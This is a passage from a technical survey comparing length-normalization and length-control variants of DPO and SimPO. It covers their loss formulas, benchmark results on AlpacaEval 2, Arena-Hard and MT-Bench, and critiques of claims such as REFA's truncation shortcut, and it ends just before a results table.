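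The paper's results are consistent with this reading. Liu and colleagues trained three model families on UltraFeedback, each in Base and Instruct (or Chat) set-ups like those of Meng and colleagues. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average answer length in tokens.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B Base | 6.6%, 220 | 6.7%, 266 | 7.6%, 198 | 8.8%, 259 | 10.4%, 208 |
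| Llama-2-13B Chat | 23.5%, 452 | 25.5%, 487 | 26.3%, 461 | 26.1%, 484 | 28.2%, 449 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 8.4%, 167 | 12.6%, 235 | 12.2%, 155 | 14.6%, 200 | 16.8%, 144 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 38.3%, 326 | 40.2%, 393 | 41.1%, 318 | 40.8%, 368 | 44.0%, 308 |
| Qwen2-7B Base | 7.6%, 173 | 10.2%, 204 | 8.8%, 168 | 10.9%, 187 | 12.1%, 155 |
| Qwen2-7B Instruct | 34.1%, 373 | 35.6%, 437 | 38.9%, 365 | 37.1%, 399 | 40.9%, 356 |

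LD-DPO's answers are within 13 tokens of R-DPO's in every row, and shorter than the starting model's. SamPO, which discounts both models' tokens equally, produces answers 32 to 60 tokens longer than LD-DPO's. The match between LD-DPO and R-DPO could be a coincidence, since λ varied between models while R-DPO's α stayed at 0.05, but anyone implementing LD-DPO should check how the code treats the reference model.

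### How good are LD-DPO's results?

According to the abstract, answers are 10 to 40% shorter than DPO's. Based on the table, the reduction ranges from 8% (Llama-2-13B Chat) to 39% (Llama-3-8B Base) on AlpacaEval 2, and from 6 to 24% on MT-Bench.

In all six settings, LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate, 2 to 5 points above R-DPO, and the highest MT-Bench score, though by as little as 0.01. On Arena-Hard, which has no length adjustment, LD-DPO won 31.2% with Qwen2-7B Instruct, against 23.4% for DPO, but was about level with DPO on the other two chat models (10.1% against 10.2%, and 28.0% against 27.6%). Its answers were 9 to 13% shorter than DPO's on all three models.

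Some of the gap between LD-DPO and R-DPO may come from extra tuning of LD-DPO. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of λ and identified the best for each model, apparently by its scores on these same benchmarks, but used a single α for R-DPO.

One of the paper's examples shows how extra text can hurt. A logic puzzle states that Anne is cold and that cold people are furry, then asks whether Anne is furry. The DPO model concludes in its first step that she is. It then works through Bob, Dave, Gary and several rules that have nothing to do with Anne, and after 231 tokens answers "Cannot be determined." The LD-DPO model answers correctly in 43 tokens. On ProofWriter, the full set of such puzzles, accuracy with Llama-3-8B Instruct was 58.7% for LD-DPO, 57.4% for SamPO and 56.1% for DPO, so the methods typically differ much less than they do in this example.

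### Do SamPO's gains hold up?

Lu and colleagues report larger gains for SamPO than Liu and colleagues do. Lu's team trained Tulu2-13B-SFT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback to compare SamPO with DPO, R-DPO, SimPO and several other variants.

| Model and method | Average of five benchmarks | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2, before | 49.7 | 10.0% | 262 |
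| Tulu2, DPO | 52.8 | 15.0% | 372 |
| Tulu2, R-DPO | 52.6 | 13.4% | 250 |
| Tulu2, SamPO | 53.0 | 17.6% | 339 |
| Llama-3, before | 61.1 | 22.9% | 421 |
| Llama-3, DPO | 62.8 | 23.2% | 422 |
| Llama-3, R-DPO | 61.8 | 27.4% | 377 |
| Llama-3, SamPO | 64.2 | 32.0% | 375 |

With Tulu2, SamPO's answers were 9% shorter than DPO's but still 29% longer than before training, so SamPO removed less than a third of the length that DPO added. The abstract's largest gain over DPO, 12 points, comes from comparing iterative SamPO with a single round of DPO on Llama-3. Compared with iterative DPO, the gain was under 10 points.

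Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets from the original DPO experiments and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the SFT model's. On HH dialogues, SamPO won 82.8% of comparisons with 113 tokens per answer, while DPO won 74.5% with 250. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so most of the DPO model's answers must have reached or come close to the limit. On TL;DR, SamPO also won more often than DPO (65.7% against 61.0%), but its summaries were longer (70 tokens against 54). Equalizing the number of tokens in the loss therefore does not guarantee shorter answers.

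Human annotators also rated SamPO's answers higher. Lu and colleagues applied DPO and SamPO to a model based on Qwen1.5-72B, using about 480,000 preference pairs, and had 30 annotators mark answers as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers rose from 85.3% with DPO to 87.5% with SamPO for reading comprehension, from 57.4% to 63.6% for role-play, and from 73.3% to 83.6% for logical reasoning. Marking each answer separately leaves less room for length bias than choosing between two. Lu and colleagues give no answer lengths for this model, so it is unclear whether SamPO also made its answers more concise.

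The two other teams tested SamPO in seven settings. In all seven, it raised the length-controlled win rate and shortened answers relative to DPO, but the size of the effect varied widely. In Liu and colleagues' six settings, the win rate rose by 0.6 to 2.1 points and answers were 1 to 15% shorter. They found a gain of only 0.6 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Lu and colleagues had found almost 9. In Xiao and colleagues' test on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 12.9% to 22.4% and answers were 16% shorter.

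Training strength may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch at β = 0.1, Lu and colleagues trained for three epochs at the same β, and Xiao and colleagues used a much smaller β of 0.01. In separate one-epoch runs on Llama-3, Lu and colleagues found that lowering β from 0.5 to 0.01 raised SamPO's length-controlled win rate from 26.7% to 33.1% and shortened its answers from 424 to 317 tokens. With ordinary DPO, Park and colleagues had found that answers got longer as β fell, although they used different models.

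### Why does POET help?

Xiao and colleagues were concerned with how responses begin, not with making them shorter. A model writes from left to right, so a poor opening affects everything after it, and the first tokens are also the hardest to predict. In a long response, however, the DPO reward gives these few tokens no more weight than the hundreds that follow. Cutting the longer response should give its opening a larger share of the training signal.

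The POET paper applied POET to DPO and SimPO. It used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, so its scores are not comparable with those of the other two papers. Lengths on AlpacaEval 2 are apparently in characters.

| Starting model | Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | DPO | 12.9% | 10.6% | 1,569 | 11.2% |
| | DPO + POET | 24.7% | 17.7% | 1,401 | 14.6% |
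| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 16.9% | 14.4% | 1,644 | 18.6% |
| | DPO + POET | 28.4% | 21.4% | 1,403 | 25.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 65.9% | 63.3% | 1,998 | 36.3% |
| | DPO + POET | 70.4% | 58.2% | 1,615 | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | DPO | 78.4% | 76.1% | 2,026 | 61.2% |
| | DPO + POET | 79.7% | 72.2% | 1,756 | 61.7% |

For the Base models, every score rose while answers became shorter, so the judge's bias toward longer answers can't easily explain the gains. For Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose, but the raw win rate and the Arena-Hard score fell. Xiao and colleagues attribute lower raw win rates to the judge's length bias. The shorter answers may also have left out something useful.

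The paper offers a theorem to justify the cut. The theorem assumes that each label marks which of two openings has the higher total reward, counting the reward earned so far and the reward still to come under the optimal policy. Training on such labels leads to the same optimal policy as training on whole responses. But the proof works for any cutting points, including a different one in each response, so it doesn't justify making the lengths equal.

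On Mistral-Base, Xiao and colleagues also tested the effect of emphasizing the opening of each response while leaving the lengths unequal. When they cut each response to a fixed percentage of its own length, the length-controlled win rate reached 17.2% at best, compared with 12.9% for uncut pairs and 24.7% for POET. They also tested D²PO, which gives later tokens exponentially less weight without equalizing the two responses' lengths. It scored 15.1% and produced longer answers than DPO.

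SamPO counts equal numbers of tokens from the two responses but takes them from anywhere in each, and it scored 22.4% in the same test. Most of POET's gain over DPO in this setting therefore seems to come from equal token counts, with at most a small part from attention to the opening. Xiao and colleagues' 2026 summary of the paper still attributes the benefit of equal lengths to greater sensitivity to the opening.

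The opening of a response may matter more in safety training, because a refusal is usually clear from the first words. After training on pairs labelled for safety, the Mistral model responded safely to 45.2% of harmful requests with DPO and 82.1% with POET. The experiment included no comparison with SamPO or with unequal cuts, so the opening's contribution is unknown here too.

With SimPO, POET raised the length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 20.0% to 24.2%, although SimPO's averaging already removes the effect of token count and SamPO's sampling gave no improvement. One explanation is that later tokens are easier to predict, so a longer response, which has a larger share of them, gets a higher average log-probability. SimPO has no reference model to cancel this out. POET cuts both responses at the same point, so it compares tokens in the same positions. It also made SimPO's answers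 9% longer on Mistral-Base and 11% longer on Llama-3-Base, so its benefit there did not come from shorter answers.

### What the extra tokens may contain

All three methods discount tokens regardless of their content. Suppose the chosen response reaches the right total in 200 tokens, while the rejected one is 300 tokens long and gives a wrong total after 250 tokens of correct calculation. POET removes the wrong total and trains the model to avoid the correct steps. LD-DPO keeps the wrong total at reduced weight. SamPO includes each of the 300 tokens in two-thirds of draws, so if the error is a single token, three epochs with a fresh draw in each would miss it about 4% of the time. If the longer response is instead the chosen one and ends with a necessary caveat, POET removes the caveat and never trains the model to produce it.

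The extra tokens include the longer response's EOS token. When the longer response is chosen, POET still lowers the probability of stopping where the rejected one ended, but no longer raises the probability of stopping where the chosen one ended. That could lengthen answers. When the shorter response is chosen, POET no longer lowers the probability of stopping where the longer one ended, which could shorten answers. The net effect depends on the data and the loss, and may partly explain why POET shortened answers with DPO and lengthened them with SimPO.

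Xiao and colleagues tested how often truncating the longer response makes the preference label wrong. They had a model complete the truncated response, then used ArmoRM to compare the result with the shorter response. The ranking stayed the same in 98.5% of on-policy pairs labelled by ArmoRM, 93.8% of on-policy pairs labelled by a weaker reward model, and 91.4% of UltraFeedback pairs. With SimPO, POET gained 2.0 points on the first set and lost 2.8 on the second, which they take as evidence that POET needs rankings that truncation doesn't change. But POET's largest gains came from training on UltraFeedback, where rankings were least consistent. They note that the 91.4% figure may be too low, because the model that completed the UltraFeedback responses hadn't written the originals.

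LD-DPO's settings give more direct evidence that the extra tokens contain something useful. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell as λ approached 0. The best value was 0.3 for Llama-2-13B Chat and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B Instruct, and the best values for the Base models were somewhat lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models can learn more from the extra text. However, if the reference model keeps its full sum, a lower λ also strengthens the length penalty, which could explain the fall in scores instead.

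Discounting the extra tokens did not consistently lower accuracy on GSM8K, although losing a response's ending should matter most in maths. Compared with DPO, LD-DPO changed accuracy by −0.6 to +1.5 points. SamPO lost 1.9 points on Tulu2 and gained 1.0 on Llama-3. POET lost 2.5 and 2.0 points on the two Llama-3 models and gained 1.0 and 3.1 on Mistral and Gemma. But these models were all trained on general chat data, where the last line seldom decides which response is better. Xiao and colleagues accept that POET may not suit tasks that depend on the final answer, and add that developers rarely use DPO for them. Ling's developers, however, compared their DPO variants partly on maths and coding.

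## What changes when the reward is an average per token?

Length normalization divides a response's summed score by its number of tokens. It matters most in methods without a reference model, because a response's reward is then β times its log-probability, and every extra token lowers it. If a model gives each token a log-probability of −1 on average, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 50-token answer scores −50. If the annotator chose the longer answer, training has to close a gap of 50 that comes from length alone. This would require a large change, such as raising the long answer's average log-probability to −0.5, which takes a typical token's probability from 0.37 to 0.61, or lowering the short answer's average to −2, a typical probability of 0.14. With averages, both answers score −1, so there is no gap to close.

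Summing also distorts which pairs the model learns from. With β = 0.1, this pair starts with a margin of −5 and a weight of 0.993 if the longer answer is chosen, or a margin of +5 and a weight of 0.007 if the shorter one is. The model therefore trains almost entirely on pairs whose chosen response is longer. R-DPO would start with the same weights if its length term had the wrong sign and α were 0.1.

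### The SimPO loss

Meng and colleagues built SimPO's loss on these averages:

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

In one set-up in the SimPO paper, dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10%. The paper also argues that average log-probability is close to what guides a model's writing. That is a loose description, since sampling picks one token at a time and never compares the averages of whole answers.

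The constant γ is the target margin between the chosen and rejected responses. A pair's weight falls to 0.5 when its margin reaches γ, which corresponds to a gap of γ/β in average log-probability. On Mistral-Base, the best settings were β = 2 and γ = 1.6. These give a target gap of 0.8, at which a typical chosen token is 2.2 times as probable as a typical rejected one. On Mistral-Instruct, with β = 2.5 and γ = 0.3, the target gap is 0.12 and the factor is only 1.13.

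Raising γ steadily increased the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response scored higher, but it also made the chosen responses less probable. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Setting γ to 0 lowered it from 21.5% to 16.8% on Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct. Only the averaging corrects for length, because γ is the same for every pair.

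The gradient for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ(γ − margin) · [ (1/n_w) Σ_t ∇ log π(w_t) − (1/n_l) Σ_t ∇ log π(l_t) ]

where the margin is β times the difference between the two averages. With 300 chosen and 200 rejected tokens, each chosen token has a coefficient of 1/300 and each rejected token 1/200. The coefficients add up to 1 for both responses, whereas in DPO they add up to 300 and 200. The price is that a single token counts for less in a long response than in a short one, which can cause problems of its own.

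Two earlier methods also used averages. RRHF (2023) has a ranking term, max(0, average log-probability of y_l − average log-probability of y_w), which is zero when the chosen response has the higher average. It also has a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen response, which still sums over tokens. ORPO (2024) also combines imitation with a comparison. For each response, it computes p, the exponential of the average log-probability, and then compares the two responses' odds, p/(1 − p).

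*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) showed that ORPO is close to SimPO. When the chosen response has the higher average log-probability, ORPO's comparison term is never larger than a SimPO loss with γ = 0 and β = 1/(1 − p_l), and the two are nearly equal when the averages are close. If the rejected response's average is −1, this β is about 1.6, not far from the values Meng and colleagues chose.

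### What happens when SimPO stops averaging?

Meng and colleagues tested the effect of averaging the reward per token by removing the averaging from SimPO. The lengths on AlpacaEval 2 are apparently in characters and those on Arena-Hard in tokens.

| | Mistral-Base, averaged | Mistral-Base, summed | Mistral-Instruct, averaged | Mistral-Instruct, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.5% | 11.9% | 32.1% | 19.1% |
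| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 20.8% | 13.2% | 34.8% | 19.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, answer length | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 16.6% | 9.4% | 21.0% | 16.3% |
| Arena-Hard, answer length | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

Summing the reward over tokens instead of averaging it lowered every win rate. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output, and on Arena-Hard both models' answers became over 20% longer. But extra length cannot explain the whole loss, because on AlpacaEval 2 Mistral-Instruct's length-controlled win rate fell by 13 points even though its answers became 6% shorter.

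After training with sums, the model gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one when the chosen response was shorter. This fits the weights calculated above, which give such pairs almost no influence. After training with averages, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability regardless of the difference in length.

How much summing hurts performance may depend on β. A β of 2 suits averages but is extreme for sums. With a log-probability of −1 per token, a pair of 300 and 200 tokens would start with a margin of 200 or −200, depending on which answer is preferred. Meng and colleagues give no separate β for the summed runs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports much better results for SimPO without averaging, with length-controlled win rates of 30.5% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.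 Those are within about two points of Meng and colleagues' results with averaging (32.1% and 44.7%). The two papers may have used different data and settings, but the newer results suggest that summing need not hurt as much as it did in the original test. On Mistral, the raw win rate was 38.2%, nearly eight points above the length-controlled one, so those answers were probably still too long.

Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the length of a held-out response and its average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, whose correlation was similar to the SFT model's. They take a strong correlation as a sign of length exploitation.

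The correlation does not predict how much a model will write, as the SimPO paper acknowledges in a footnote. SimPO has a weaker correlation than DPO, but its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four set-ups and 3% shorter in the fourth. Averaging removes one incentive to write more, but the model can still learn from the preference labels to write long answers.

### LN-DPO keeps the reference model

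DPO's reference model already removes the gap between −100 and −50, so the case for averaging is weaker. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, made it and named the resulting method LN-DPO. Meng and colleagues added the same loss to an appendix of their paper at about the same time. The loss is

L_LN-DPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − (β/|y_l|) · log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ]

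The margin is now β · (m_w − m_l), where m_w and m_l are the average log-ratios per token of the chosen and rejected responses. When every token in the 300-token and 200-token responses has a log-ratio of 0.01, the margin is zero, whichever response was chosen. If the chosen response averages 0.01 more per token than the rejected one, the margin is 0.01β, whether the responses have 50 tokens or 1,000.

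Ahrabian and colleagues accept that the reference model already normalizes for length to some extent. They are concerned about variance, because a sum of log-ratios varies more in longer responses. But dividing by length overcorrects if the tokens' log-ratios vary independently. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum then has a standard deviation of 2 for 100 tokens and 6 for 900 tokens, while the average has a standard deviation of 0.02 for 100 tokens and 0.007 for 900. Averaging therefore makes short responses noisier than long ones, and equalizing the noise requires dividing by the square root of the length. Dividing by length is the right correction for a shift that affects all tokens alike, because the sum then grows in proportion to length.

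Averages are much smaller than sums, so LN-DPO needs a larger β than DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* converts a DPO β into an LN-DPO β by averaging the two lengths in each pair, taking the median over all pairs, and multiplying the DPO β by that median. If the median is 250 tokens, a DPO β of 0.1 becomes 25. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values from 1 to 3.5 for LN-DPO. With the same median, 2.5 would equal a DPO β of 0.01, which lets the model move much further from the reference model than the usual 0.1 does. The DPO and LN-DPO runs in a comparison can therefore differ in how far β lets the model move, as well as in whether the reward is averaged.

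LN-DPO can also be written as SimPO with a different γ for every pair, as Ahrabian and colleagues point out. With β included, it is

γ for the pair = β · [ average log π_ref(y_w|x) − average log π_ref(y_l|x) ]

Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.2 and the rejected one −0.9. SimPO with β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4 starts with a weight of 0.90 on this pair. With the labels swapped, the weight would be 0.66. SimPO therefore starts by giving more weight to pairs where the rejected response has the higher average log-probability, including pairs that are mislabeled. LN-DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 on every pair. Ahrabian and colleagues expect these equal starting weights to make LN-DPO less sensitive to wrong labels and less prone to overfitting.

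### Is averaging a length penalty?

Zhao and colleagues treat averaging and R-DPO's penalty as two forms of the same correction. Averaging replaces a reward r with r/|y|, while the penalty replaces it with r − α|y|. They claim in a single sentence that maximizing r/|y| is equivalent to maximizing r − α|y| for some value of α, which may depend on the prompt.

For choosing the best response to a prompt, dividing the reward by length is equivalent to subtracting a fixed penalty for each token. Let r be a response's total reward, |y| its length in tokens, and α the highest reward per token that any response to the prompt achieves. Then r − α|y| is zero for the response that achieves α and zero or less for all others, so that response ranks first under both rules. Suppose one response earns a reward of 6 with 200 tokens and another earns 7 with 300. The second has the higher total, but the first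 earns more per token (0.030 against 0.023). With α = 0.03, the first scores 0 and the second −2.

DPO compares two given responses, though, and the equivalence works differently there. We can rearrange the LN-DPO margin with the same algebra that split the DPO margin into two parts:

LN-DPO margin = DPO margin with β′ + α(n_w − n_l), where β′ = β/n_avg and α = −β′ · m_avg

This has the form of the R-DPO loss, with values of β′ and α that differ from pair to pair. The length term penalizes long answers (α is positive) only if m_avg is negative, meaning that the tokens in the two responses have become less likely on average, as happens with likelihood displacement. If the tokens have become more likely, α is negative and the length term favours long answers.

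For the pair of 300 and 200 tokens, β = 25 gives β′ = 0.1. If every token's log-ratio is 0.01, α is −0.001. If training has lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, α is 0.0033 and adds 0.33 to the DPO margin of 0.5. Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01 or more in their main comparison, so the implied penalty is fairly weak in this example. The implied penalty is also zero at the start of training, when all log-ratios are zero, whereas R-DPO's penalty applies in full from the first step.

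Unlike R-DPO's fixed length term, the one in LN-DPO depends on the policy, so it changes the gradient of each token as well as the weight of each pair, and produces the coefficients 1/n_w and 1/n_l. Zhao and colleagues give these coefficients as the reason averaging limits verbosity, since they discount each token of a long response. The comparison with a length penalty describes the value of the loss but leaves out this part of the mechanism. (Their table of methods also prints R-DPO's length term with the wrong sign, as the survey by Winata and colleagues does.)

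They reinterpret γ as well. When they added a constant margin to DPO or LN-DPO, results got worse, so they doubted that SimPO benefits from the margin itself. They suggest that γ stands in for a reference model, a hypothetical one in which the chosen response's average log-probability always exceeds the rejected one's by the same amount. No actual model need behave like this, but the idea leads to a loss that blends SimPO and LN-DPO:

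margin = β · (policy's gap) − a · β · (reference model's gap) − (1 − a) · γ

Each gap is the average per-token log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. SimPO corresponds to a = 0 and LN-DPO to a = 1. In experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a = 0.25 worked better than either 0 or 1.

### Does averaging improve DPO?

In their appendix, Meng and colleagues report that averaging the reward per token raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on Mistral-Base from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO's 21.5%. On Mistral-Instruct, it lowered the win rate from 26.8% to 21.7%, far below SimPO's 32.1%. Arena-Hard scores also rose on Mistral-Base, from 10.4% to 15.2%, and fell on Mistral-Instruct, from 16.3% to 15.6%.

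Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the length bias in the Mistral-Base pairs, which the Mistral-Instruct pairs largely lack. This explains why averaging might not help Mistral-Instruct, but not why it lowered its score by five points. If both responses in each pair have the same length, LN-DPO is DPO with a smaller effective β for long pairs than for short ones. The drop might come from that variation in β, or from a β that was wrong overall.

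Zhao and colleagues found a gain with on-policy pairs, like those used for Mistral-Instruct. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three epochs on pairs labelled by ArmoRM. The length-controlled win rate rose from 41.9% with DPO to 44.3% with the averaged version, LN-DPO, while the raw win rate stayed at about 42% and answers became 10% shorter. With Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4, the length-controlled rate rose from 57.8% to 61.4%. However, LN-DPO also used a learning rate more than three times that of DPO (1e-6 against 3e-7), so averaging may not account for the whole gain.

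Averaging seemed more important in the full method, RainbowPO, which also uses the blended reference and weights each pair based on how uncertain the model is. Removing averaging lowered the length-controlled win rate from 51.7% to 45.7% and made answers 12% longer. Removing either of the other two components lowered the win rate by about one to three points.

Ahrabian and colleagues ran the most extensive search of settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on a dataset about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from a different dataset. A separate reward model scored the answers, which were limited to 256 tokens. The table compares each method's best run. The lengths and KL divergences for LN-DPO and SimPO are calculated from percentage changes in the paper.

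| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, relative to DPO | – | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Average length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55 | 41 | 44 |

LN-DPO's best run matched DPO's in quality with 16% fewer tokens. In direct comparisons, the reward model preferred LN-DPO's answer 49.5% of the time and DPO's 49.0%. Much of the fall in KL divergence comes from the shorter answers. KL divergence per token fell by about 12% for LN-DPO and rose slightly for SimPO.

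Ahrabian and colleagues stress that LN-DPO and SimPO were also more reliable across settings. DPO's results dropped sharply between its best run and the run at its 75th percentile, and many DPO runs hardly improved on the SFT model. But the researchers varied β by a factor of 50 for DPO and only 3.5 for LN-DPO, so DPO's results were bound to vary more. The advantage in length also shrank outside the best runs, and among the top quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

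The results in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) show no general gain in quality. On the original AlpacaEval, which reports raw win rates, LN-DPO scored slightly below DPO on all three models tested: 93.0% against 94.7% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 91.3% against 91.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 78.4% against 79.6% on OLMo-7B-SFT. A judge that favours longer answers could produce differences this small. The paper's own method, which adds a regularization term to LN-DPO, beat DPO only on OLMo.

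### Use in released models

Developers have adopted LN-DPO despite these mixed results. The Tülu 3 team, which built a family of open models released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, recommended it, and the institute's training code offers it as an option. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, followed that recommendation and used the averaged loss with β = 5. The paper's stated reasons are that averaging treats responses of different lengths fairly and avoids instability when the mix of lengths varies between batches. The paper also calls DPO itself "inherently length-normalized", but the averaging comes from that option in the training code.

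Liquid AI's LFM2 models (2025) use a broader family of averaged losses. In the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the loss has the form

L = −E[ ω · f(Δ − m) + λ · g(δ) ]

Here Δ is the LN-DPO margin and m is a target margin similar to γ. The second term uses δ = σ(r_w) − σ(r_l), where r_w and r_l are the two responses' averaged rewards. If both rewards fall by the same amount, Δ stays the same but δ generally changes, so the second term depends on the level of each reward as well as the gap between them. Setting ω = 1, f = log σ, m = 0 and λ = 0 gives LN-DPO. Keeping only the second term, with g(δ) = δ, gives an averaged form of the APO-zero method.

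*Limite 1B* describes a 2026 mathematical reasoning model whose developers used LN-DPO to keep the preference signal from favouring shorter or longer responses. The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, with both models in reasoning mode. The developers trained for one epoch of 140 steps, with 128 pairs per step, β = 5 and a peak learning rate of 3e-6.

These pairs could be very long, as the training context held up to 65,536 tokens. At such lengths, small per-token changes produce a large sum. If training raises each token's log-ratio by 0.001, a 30,000-token response has a summed log-ratio of 30, and at β = 0.1 its implicit reward is 3. If the rejected response's summed log-ratio has barely changed, the pair's weight falls below 0.05 and the model learns little more from it. With averaging and β = 5, the reward is 0.005, and the weight stays close to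 0.5.

A β of 5 is also a much weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model for long reasoning than for ordinary chat. It corresponds to a DPO β of 0.01 when responses have 500 tokens, but 0.001 when they have 5,000. Developers who copy the setting from a chat model to a reasoning model therefore weaken that constraint. It is impossible to tell from Limite's final scores whether this mattered, because three rounds of reinforcement learning and two of supervised fine-tuning came after LN-DPO.

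## What can go wrong with length normalization?

Averaging a response's score over its tokens may let a model lower its loss without improving its answers, and it changes the policy that training aims for.

### The truncation shortcut

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, describe a shortcut in methods such as SimPO, which average log-probabilities and have no reference model. They call it URSLA, for "Uncertainty Reduction with Sequence Length Assertion". Their argument has three steps:

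1. The loss falls when the average log-probability of a rejected response falls.
2. Shorter responses tend to have lower average log-probabilities.
3. A model can therefore lower the loss by making poor responses shorter, without learning what is wrong with them.

Suppose a rejected response has 200 tokens. The average log-probability is −1.5 over the first 100 tokens and −0.9 over the last 100, because the topic and wording are easier to predict by then. The whole response averages −1.2. If it ended after 100 tokens, it would average about −1.5, and any error in the first half would remain.

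The first step follows from the SimPO loss, but the other two are less certain.

### Does average log-probability rise with length?

On UltraFeedback, Gupta and colleagues found that longer responses have higher average log-probabilities under both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Meng and colleagues also found a positive rank correlation for their SFT model, but at about 0.34 it allows many exceptions.

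Both measurements compare different responses, but the shortcut depends on what happens when a single response gets shorter. Long responses might have higher averages for other reasons, such as containing more lists and repeated phrases. The formal conjecture is also very weak, since a single coherent response whose average uncertainty falls as it gets longer would make it true. The shortcut works only if this pattern holds for typical rejected responses. It probably does, since later tokens are usually easier to predict, but the conjecture does not establish it.

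### Can training shorten a rejected response?

The third step has a more serious problem. The responses in a preference pair are fixed text, so training can change the probabilities of their tokens but cannot remove any. Writing shorter poor answers therefore does not lower the model's loss on those pairs. In iterative training, the shorter answers would appear in the next round's pairs, but the gradient is computed only from the current round's.

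A weaker version of the argument holds. Lowering the log-probability of a rejected response tends to raise the EOS probability at every step before its end, so the model could learn to stop partway through similar text. But DPO's summed log-probability creates the same incentive, and averaging usually weakens it. Suppose the EOS probability at one point in a 200-token rejected response rises from near zero to 0.99. The log-probability of the token that actually comes next falls by about 4.6. This adds 0.46 to the margin in DPO with β = 0.1, but only 0.046 in SimPO with β = 2. With these settings, averaging strengthens the incentive only when the rejected response is shorter than 20 tokens.

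Averaging also gives the final EOS token more weight in a shorter response, as it does every other token. When the chosen response is the longer one, training therefore lowers the EOS probability at the end of the rejected response more strongly than it raises it at the end of the chosen one. Chosen responses are usually longer in UltraFeedback, so training on it should favour longer answers. This fits the extra length of SimPO's answers in most of the set-ups that Meng and colleagues tested.

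Poor answers could still get shorter while good ones get longer, and the average length would not show this. Researchers could check by training one copy of a model with SimPO and another with DPO, then comparing the lengths of the worst answers. The main experiments in the REFA paper do not separate good answers from poor ones. They show that SimPO's answers are shorter than REFA's, but REFA deliberately encourages length.

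### REFA's regularizer on the EOS token

REFA extends SimPO to several responses per prompt. Responses with above-average reward scores form the chosen set, and the others form the rejected set. With s(y) for β times a response's average log-probability, the loss for a prompt is

L = −log[ Σ_chosen e^s(y) / ( Σ_chosen e^s(y) + g · Σ_rejected e^s(y) ) ] + R

where g sets the weight of the rejected responses. With one response in each set, the first term is the SimPO loss with γ = log g. The second term, R, is the regularizer meant to prevent truncation:

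R = λ · Σ_y P(EOS at the end of y) · max(0, n_max − |y|)

Here n_max is the length of the longest response to the same prompt. The penalty for a response grows with the probability of stopping where it stopped, and with how far its length falls below n_max.

Suppose a prompt has responses of 100 and 300 tokens, and λ is 0.00005, a value that Gupta and colleagues recommend. If the model gives the EOS token a probability of 0.8 at the end of the shorter response, the penalty is 0.008. This is small, but averaging also makes the push in the other direction small. In SimPO with β = 2 and a pair weight of 0.5, the loss raises the log-probability of each token in a 100-token chosen response with a coefficient of 0.01. The regularizer lowers the log-probability of the EOS token with a coefficient of 0.008, which cancels most of that increase for the EOS token.

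The regularizer therefore discourages short answers even when they are complete. The sum covers the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, and the longest response may be long only because of padding. Gupta and colleagues found that answers got longer as λ increased.

Gupta and colleagues also designed two regularizers for controlling length in general. One adds −λ · log P(EOS at the end of y) to the loss for every response, including rejected ones, which raises the probability of stopping where those responses stop. Answers got shorter as λ increased, and the length-controlled win rate was highest at a λ of about 0.1. The other regularizer penalizes EOS probability before a set token budget and rewards it afterwards. With budgets from 128 to 512 tokens, the average length moved towards the budget as λ increased, though strict enforcement lowered win rates. These tests suggest that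 training can change answer length substantially through the EOS token. A single budget suits some prompts badly, and they note that a strong penalty can push answers past their natural end.

### How much does REFA gain?

The table compares SimPO with REFA-Dynamic, the main version of the method. Gupta and colleagues took the SimPO scores from the original SimPO paper.

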